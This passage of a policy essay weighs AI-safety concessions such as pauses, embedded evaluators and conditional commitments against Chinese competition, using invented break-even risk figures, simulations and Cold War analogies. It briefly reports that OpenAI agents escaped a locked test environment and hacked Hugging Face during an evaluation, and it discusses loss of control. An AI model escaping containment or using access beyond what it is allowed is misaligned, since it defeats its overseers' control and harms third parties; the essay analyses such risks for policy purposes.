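The lag calculation shows how much a concession would shorten the lead, but not whether it would raise or lower total risk. To work that out, we need the chance that a Western laboratory is first to build a very dangerous kind of AI, and the chance of catastrophe if it is first and if it is not. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose a Western laboratory has a 0.8 chance of getting there first. The risk of catastrophe is 0.10 if it does and 0.20 if a Chinese developer does. The total risk is

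0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12

In this example, a concession cuts the Western risk to 0.07 but also makes a Western win less likely. If the chance of a Western win falls to 0.7, the concession lowers total risk to 0.109. If the chance falls to 0.6, the concession raises total risk slightly, to 0.122. The break-even chance is about 0.615.

A general rule gives the largest fall in the Western chance that a concession can justify:

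(original Western chance × cut in Western risk) / (Chinese risk − new Western risk)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.03 / 0.13, or about 18 percentage points. The numerator is the benefit when the West still wins, and the denominator is the extra risk when China wins instead.

The next table changes only the Chinese risk. The Western risk still falls from 0.10 to 0.07, and the Western chance starts at 0.8.

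| Risk if a Chinese developer is first | Break-even chance of a Western win | Fall the concession can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | All 80 points |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 30 points |
| 0.20 | 0.615 | 18 points |
| 0.40 | 0.727 | 7 points |

If Chinese and Western developers start out equally risky, the concession lowers total risk unless it makes a Chinese win certain, in which case total risk stays the same. If the Chinese risk is four times the original Western risk, the same concession can reduce the West's chance of winning by only seven points before total risk rises. The margin is also small if the concession barely reduces Western risk. If it cut that risk only to 0.09, the break-even chance of a Western win would again be about 0.727, even with the Chinese risk at 0.20.

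Whether a particular demand raises or lowers total risk usually depends on how much it reduces the West's chance of building the dangerous system first, which is very hard to estimate. Losing a month may hardly matter if the system is still five years away, because the laboratory has time to recover, but it could matter a great deal if both sides are close. Someone who claims that a month of testing would lower the West's chance by 20 percentage points should explain how, given a lag of at least four months.

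The concession may also change the other numbers. If a narrower lead makes the Western laboratory hurry, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, its risk falls by less than campaigners hoped. Chinese developers may copy the measure, which would lower their risk too. If the Western chance drops to 0.6 but the Chinese risk drops from 0.20 to 0.18, the total is 0.114, so a concession that looked slightly harmful lowers total risk.

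### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead for authoritarian ends. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since policies that hold back Chinese developers also protect its sales. But people with no commercial stake share the fear, and the Chinese rules that make chatbots repeat official answers give some support for it.

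The leading Chinese developers' thinner published testing, DeepSeek's weak resistance to jailbreaks and the release of open weights all point the same way.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns misuse of today's models, and a model that a criminal can easily trick isn't necessarily one that its developer would lose control of. Whoever builds a system more capable than any before it will face problems nobody has solved, and passing an ordinary jailbreak test won't show that they have solved them. The Chinese state can also stop a company more quickly than Washington can, although it may not want to stop a national champion that is winning.

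The race itself can make a Chinese developer more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. A Chinese company that got ahead in a desperate race would probably have taken fewer precautions than if the race had been calmer. The risk from a Chinese developer in the calculation therefore depends partly on what the West does.

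The evidence supports a somewhat higher risk of misuse for Chinese models, particularly if their weights are open. It doesn't establish the invented example's assumption that a Chinese developer is twice as likely to lose control of its AI.

Political harm should be counted separately because it could happen even if the technology works perfectly. Suppose a critic thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.10 on both sides but considers a safe Chinese lead a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. The critic should then count a Chinese win as 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2, or 0.28. The break-even chance of a Western win becomes about 0.69, so the concession can lower that chance by 11 points instead of all 80. This harm plays the same role as enmity in the race model. A critic who includes it should say so, because the argument is then about who holds power rather than who builds safer AI. Someone who distrusts American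 companies or the American government could add a similar harm to a Western win.

### One-sided restraint in a fuller simulation

Gan simulated a leader and a follower that each create a risk of catastrophe as their models improve. The follower races throughout and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Gan used very pessimistic inputs from the AI Futures Project, so the chance of global catastrophe starts at 80% and only the comparisons between policies are useful here.

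| What the leader does | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the computing power for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Moves a fifth of its computing power from customers to safety | 57% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
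| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies illustrate what critics fear. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. But when the follower is racing too, they raise global risk, because they slow the leader late, when models are most dangerous, and let the follower catch up. A campaigner who looked only at the leader's risk would choose the wrong policy.

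The one-sided pause does much better, bringing the risk down to 29%, provided the laboratory spends it on safety research. A 12-month pause by both countries would bring it to 27%, so the follower's refusal to join makes little difference. The follower's participation matters more for longer pauses, because the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint pause of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7%.

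The leader can move computing power from customers to safety without losing any of its lead. If it raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% this way, its research continues at the same speed. It loses some sales, which could matter if it needs the money for its next model, but the usual objection about China has little force against such a measure.

All of these results depend heavily on what happens after someone wins. The first column of figures assumes that the winner ends the danger from both sides, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other country's. If the follower carries on, being first does little for safety, and the follower's own precautions matter most. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% for a pause with safety research falls to 47%. A Western laboratory that shares its safety methods with Chinese developers might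 reduce risk more than one that protects a few months of lead.

### Two earlier arguments about slowing down

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, because each would gain so much from refusing. AI research would move to places with looser rules, along with the least cautious researchers. Progress there would set a deadline for the paused countries, much as g/(1 − f) does in the lag calculation.

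Belrose also thought that a pause would be bad for safety research. Researchers learn by testing ideas on new models, and a pause would leave them with GPT-4 or weaker models. Meanwhile chips would keep improving. On the trend she used, price-performance doubled every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times better after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes.

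Some of this is out of date. Safety researchers now have models far beyond GPT-4 to study, so they could do much more during a pause today than in 2023. A shortage of chips also limits how much work could move to China. Her argument about hardware is still important, but its strength depends on when a pause begins and how long it lasts. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start lowers total risk even though computing power keeps growing. It adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated danger while the laboratory waits and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises risk, because the laboratory is then waiting with a much more dangerous model.

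That result assumes the danger of each improvement grows in proportion to speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, the rush after a pause could still make things worse, as Belrose feared.

The main disagreement is about how much researchers can learn during a pause. Gan assumes that safety research keeps making progress while capabilities stay fixed, but Belrose thought it would stagnate. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, slowing down has no benefit if researchers learn nothing new about safety in the extra time, because the world is just exposed to the same models for longer. Campaigners who ask for a pause should therefore be able to say what researchers will do with the time.

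In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives reasons not to dismiss a slowdown and responds to the arms-race argument against it. In one version of that argument, campaigners' criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, so the reckless ones would win the race. Grace replies that people often treat any economic force as unlimited. They assume that a rule is worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project, and that AI can't be delayed at all if it can't be delayed forever.

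Grace points out that societies often leave valuable technologies alone or develop them slowly. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement between them. These examples show that competition doesn't always drive societies to develop a valuable technology quickly. AI is harder to slow because companies already earn billions from it and governments want it for their armed forces. Grace gives a good reason to estimate the effect of a slowdown, but her examples don't show how large it would be.

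### Mistakes that change the answer

Critics and campaigners both often treat leakage as all or nothing. Critics make this mistake when they argue that a pause achieves nothing because Chinese developers will catch up. If leakage from a 12-month pause is one third, the world still gets eight months of delay. Campaigners make the reverse mistake when they show that China depends on American models and conclude that a pause would have no leakage. A follower that gets half of its progress from American models can still make the other half without them.

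Critics may also overlook the risk that the leader itself creates. In the invented example, Western-first outcomes account for 0.08 of the total risk of 0.12, even though the Western laboratory is only half as dangerous as the Chinese one, because it is much more likely to win. Protecting its lead no matter what means ignoring two thirds of the total risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

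The lag also differs between capabilities. Suppose an American laboratory delays a new model by three months and Chinese developers work independently. If they are six months behind in cyber attacks, that capability is delayed by the full three months. If they are only six weeks behind in short coding tasks, the delay for those tasks is six weeks, about half as long. If a Chinese model already leads in building websites, holding back the American one doesn't delay that capability at all. A critic is therefore wrong to cite the coding lag against a demand about cyber attacks, and a campaigner is wrong to cite the cyber lag to defend a delay of the whole model.

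## Choosing demands that hold up against Chinese competition

Western campaigners can ask for many things besides a pause, and a laboratory could grant some of them without losing any of its lead over China. Critics often discuss these campaigns as if every demand were for a pause.

The table ranks common demands mainly by the lead they cost, starting with the cheapest.

| Demand | Cost to the laboratory | What a Chinese rival could gain |
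|---|---|---|
| Protect weights and block distillation | Inconvenience for staff and customers | Nothing; it loses a way to catch up |
| Disclose test results | Staff hours | A few clues about what works |
| Admit outside evaluators | Staff time | Very little, unless secrets leak |
| Add safeguards against misuse | Some sales | Customers whom the laboratory turns away |
| Delay releases | Revenue during the delay | Sales, and perhaps the first release of a capability |
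| Train at three-quarters speed for a year | Part of the lead | 1.5 to 3 months |
| Pause training for six months | Much or all of the lead | 3 to 6 months |

In the last two rows, the low end of each range assumes that half of Chinese developers' progress comes from Western frontier models, and the high end assumes that none does.

### What each demand costs

Disclosure barely slows a laboratory, but it can help rivals. Several rivals built reasoning models within months of learning that OpenAI's o1 worked. Campaigners can avoid most of this risk by asking for test results but not training methods. Companies may also write reports that satisfy the rule but reveal little, which is harder to prevent. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, separate from its own safety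 policy. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company during training do not have to delay anything. If they need a month with each finished model, the company must delay the release but can keep training. Their access also puts more people close to the company's secrets.

A laboratory that adds safeguards against misuse, such as refusing to write working cyberattacks, loses some customers but none of its technical lead. The benefit of these safeguards may not last, though. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyberattacks, so a criminal OpenAI turns away may find an equally capable open model within that time. The benefit lasts longer if Chinese developers remove the same skill from their models, as Tencent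 and Moonshot did with their latest ones.

Delaying a release lets a laboratory keep its internal lead but does not make the model safer inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Axios reported. This happened during an evaluation, so delaying the release longer would not have prevented it.

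Slower training does cost some of the lead. Let r be the laboratory's speed as a share of normal, d the number of months it goes slowly and f the share of the follower's progress that comes from the frontier. The lead then shrinks by

(1 − f)(1 − r)d

If the leader runs at three-quarters speed for a year, an independent follower gains 1 × 0.25 × 12, or three months, and a half-dependent one gains 1.5 months. Setting r = 0 represents a full pause and gives the earlier pause formula.

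A laboratory could also slow down only its riskiest work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when AI systems that automate AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crosses one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into making that automation safer or into spreading existing AI. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they first want measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appears. One of their criteria addresses the objection to one-sided restraint by requiring that a measure not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries.

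The demands that are easiest for companies to accept are not always the most useful. For example, a well-written test report will do little to reassure someone who expects the next model to be extremely dangerous.

### Why security can widen the lead

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without doing the research or paying for the training. A Chinese developer six months behind could have the best American model overnight, though it would still need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it. Theft would also undermine a pause, because if Anthropic stopped to study a dangerous model and someone then stole it, the thief could use it without waiting.

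Blocking distillation works more slowly. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader, but gets a quarter of its progress (an invented figure) from copying the leader's outputs. If the leader blocks all copying for a year, the follower makes nine months' progress while the leader makes twelve, and the lag grows from six months to nine.

Blocking copying also means a laboratory would lose less by pausing later, because the follower can't keep learning from its existing models. But the laboratory has to tell copiers from customers, which is hard, as Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts suggests. It can check identities, limit unusual volumes of questions and hide the model's reasoning, but all of these measures annoy honest users.

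Besides chip controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Laboratories have commercial reasons to want these measures, so campaigners may not need to push hard for them. A model that is well protected against theft and distillation can also still be dangerous.

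### The parts of a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment is a promise of restraint that binds only while named rivals meet a stated condition. Suppose Google DeepMind promises to stop training stronger models for three months if one of its models can do a week of AI research unaided, provided that OpenAI and Anthropic do the same. Such a promise has four parts:

- **Trigger.** This is the event that starts the restraint, here a test result. The companies need to agree on the test beforehand, or each will argue that its own model hasn't passed.
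- **Named rivals.** If the list is too long, one refusal frees everybody. If it is too short, a company that isn't on it can overtake those that are.
- **Verification.** Each company needs a way to find out whether the others have really stopped.
- **Expiry.** The promise needs an end date or a condition for ending it. In a debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes, Matthew Barnett warned that supposedly temporary bans, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground, can become permanent.

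*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes an early scheme of this kind. If a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some work and the other developers pause related work. They resume once they have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

A company can make a conditional promise for the publicity and choose a condition that nobody will ever meet. For example, OpenAI could promise to pause once every Chinese developer had opened its data centres to American inspectors, and be fairly sure that it would never have to.

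### How the objection changed Anthropic's policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The pledge had applied whether or not the company was ahead of its competitors. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The company now publishes plans for its safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports on its models.

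This is the clearest case of the objection to one-sided restraint changing a commitment. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the change is better evidence about competition in general than about China.

The new policy gives Anthropic a reason not to pause when rivals are close, but it doesn't specify what those rivals could do to make Anthropic pause. Campaigners who want the old pledge back would probably do better to ask for a conditional commitment that specifies both. Anthropic gave up the unconditional pledge when competition got harder, and competition hasn't eased since.

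### Three proposals for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the most detailed proposal in September. He had two worries. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in ways that a more capable group could make catastrophic. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

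1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
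3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI soon made the same promise about evaluators. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that was promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

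In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He called for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of progress. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, and his answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

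The second proposal is the employees' July petition. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for an international framework that, unlike Amodei's first step, requires nothing of the signatories' employers until governments act. Some signatories were much more alarmed than the petition's measured request suggests. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming surge in AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

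David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, that the United States and China then do the same, and that an international pause follow.

| | Amodei | Employees' letter | Krueger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Individual companies | The US government | Company leaders |
| What they do first | Admit evaluators | Back an international framework | Promise to pause if others do |
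| What happens if China refuses | Evaluators stay, and democracies can still coordinate | Little, without another plan | The promises exist, but no pause begins |

Amodei's plan achieves the most if China refuses, but its second step depends on the American government. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Krueger's first step requires almost no sacrifice and would show which executives mean what they say. Altman and Amodei have both called for a slower pace, so campaigners can reasonably ask them to put their conditions in writing.

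Amodei wants to slow American development and also hold China back. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees a tension between these aims. It points out that in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and that taking away its chips does not change its view of catastrophe. Tighter chip controls may still give American laboratories more time to be careful. But Chinese officials already suspect that American calls for safety are meant to hold China back, and the controls give them a reason for that suspicion.

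### Who asks for a one-sided pause

Scott Alexander thinks that critics of an AI pause are arguing against a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone demands. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, an imaginary supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with China while his opponent keeps warning against a unilateral one. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known supporter of a pause, also wants the major powers to stop together.

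Alexander offers to criticise anyone who actually wants a unilateral pause. The director of PauseAI US, who personally prefers a unilateral pause to none, may qualify. PauseAI has also called on individual countries, on its website, to act right away. The director explained that this wording refers to each country's moral duty to stop, and that the ideal is still for everyone to pause together.

Alexander is therefore mostly right about what the main groups want, but "almost nobody" is a slight exaggeration. Campaigners are also partly to blame for the confusion. A group that protests outside OpenAI with signs reading "Pause AI" seems to be asking OpenAI to stop alone, even if the group's website explains the treaty. A group that wants a conditional pause should put the condition on its signs.

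### The surgical pause

In a surgical pause, the leader in AI stops development just before it would build dangerous AI, uses its lead for safety work, and resumes before its rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a West on the verge of dangerous AI and a China two years behind, in which case the West should pause for just under two years. Pausing late gives researchers more advanced models to study, and in theory a single leading laboratory could do it without anyone else's agreement.

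Nobody knows precisely how far ahead American laboratories are. Suppose one thinks it is eight months ahead of an independent Chinese developer and pauses for seven. If its real lead was only four months, it finishes three months behind. On the estimates from 2026, a three-month pause would be much safer, because it leaves the Americans ahead even at the low end of the range.

An American developer's nearest rival may be another American company. If Anthropic is six months ahead of DeepSeek but only three weeks ahead of OpenAI, it can pause for six months without falling behind DeepSeek, but OpenAI would overtake it after three weeks. A surgical pause therefore works better if the leading American companies take it together.

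They also have to recognise the right moment to pause. If they pause too early, researchers study the wrong models and the laboratories have less of a lead left when they need it, but if they wait too long, they already have a dangerous system. In one of the simulations discussed earlier, a 12-month pause raised total risk if it began after about the first year.

Better measurement of the American lead over China would make a surgical pause more practical. Evaluators working inside several American laboratories could compare the labs' unreleased models, and private tests could track the best Chinese models. Nobody outside China can easily test what DeepSeek hasn't released, so any estimate of the lead still needs a margin for error.

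### When restraint has invited restraint

Some campaigners hope that China will respond to American restraint with its own. Two cases from the Cold War point in opposite directions.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for the Soviet Union. Moscow joined the 1972 treaty, which banned such weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

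In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, but most of the withdrawals took place.

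The United States could take both steps without much risk because it kept a large nuclear arsenal, so the risk it took doesn't explain why the Soviet responses differed. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared that nuclear weapons might end up in the wrong hands, so Gorbachev had his own reason to bring them home. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership saw a military advantage in biological weapons and expected to get away with building them. Biological weapons were also easier to hide than nuclear ones, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

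A pause in AI training looks more like the case of 1969. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei bases his speed limit for self-improving AI on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, but satellites can't measure how fast a model is improving.

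Restraint in releasing models is easier to see. Anyone can check whether Alibaba has published its weights, and testers can find out whether a public model will help with cyber attacks. If campaigns want American restraint to encourage Chinese restraint, they should start with limits on releases. Beijing also has its own reason to worry about cyber attacks, just as Washington and Moscow both worried about loose nuclear weapons in 1991.

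The United States kept its nuclear deterrent, so Soviet cheating on biological weapons did not leave it defenceless. Two cases can't prove a rule, but this one suggests that a Western laboratory should choose unilateral measures whose consequences it could bear even if China cheats.

### The US-China dialogue

Governments could supply the verification that companies lack, but the first attempt went badly. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland for talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries nevertheless agreed that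 November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The talks lapsed under Trump and revived after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In September, Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments did announce a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

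The United States and China described their AI dialogue differently. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said in November that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control. China's public summary mentioned risks and benefits but not those subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the planned incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. Without an agreed definition of an incident, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

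Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both accounts are American. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session the governments had planned for November took place.

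None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. After the meeting, Bessent called American laboratories "our shield" and said they must keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

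The dialogue is still worth having, because exchanging details of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may lead Chinese officials to rate the danger higher. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower stops racing when it comes to see the danger as greater. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. For now, campaigners can't count on the dialogue to verify a pause, but they could ask both governments to publish a definition of a reportable incident, which wouldn't reduce either side's capability.

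### A choice between two demands

Suppose a campaign group has enough money and volunteers to press OpenAI for one thing in early 2027. It could ask OpenAI either to give outside evaluators full access to its training and let them publish what they find, or to pause training for six months. Assume that the evaluators would take up enough staff time to delay OpenAI by two weeks, and that OpenAI is four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

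| Test | Evaluators | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the lead remains? | At least 3.5 months | Between 5 months ahead and 2 months behind |
| Could another American company undo the benefit? | Not easily | Yes, by releasing the same capability |
| Do Chinese developers do anything similar? | Partly; DeepSeek paid for an independent assessment | No known case |
| Could outsiders check it? | Yes, if the evaluators can publish freely | Only with people inside |
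| What would it do for safety? | Expose problems, but not necessarily fix them | Buy time, if other laboratories also stop |

The group should ask for evaluators. Using the invented numbers in the break-even calculation, reducing Western risk from 0.10 to 0.09 would justify a drop of seven percentage points in the chance that a Western laboratory develops advanced AI first. A two-week delay is unlikely to reduce that chance by as much. The pause would do more good if everyone joined, but a pause by OpenAI alone would mostly help Anthropic and Google.

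Having evaluators inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also make it easier to ask for a pause later. The group could demand that each company commit to stop training stronger models for three months if evaluators found that a model had tried to escape its test environment, provided that the other two companies also stopped. The commitment would end early if a Chinese model matched the best American one on private tests. Even an independent Chinese developer that started four months behind would still be a month behind after the pause.

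### Signs that a demand is failing

Campaigners should decide in advance what would make them change or drop a demand. These are the most useful warnings:

- **The company agrees but the access never arrives.** If evaluators still can't see training runs after several months, the group has won an announcement. It should ask the evaluators what the company has refused them.
- **The company adds an exception for competition.** Anthropic's policy changed in this way. The group can respond by asking which rivals the company means and what they would have to do.
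- **A rival releases the same capability during the delay.** If the rival is American, the group needs a demand that covers several companies. If it is Chinese, the delay was longer than the lag for that capability.
- **The trigger never moves.** A company that keeps raising the threshold as its models approach it doesn't intend to stop.
- **Chinese developers drop a similar measure.** If Alibaba went back to publishing its flagship's weights, for example, a demand that American companies withhold theirs would achieve less, and the group should work out again how much.
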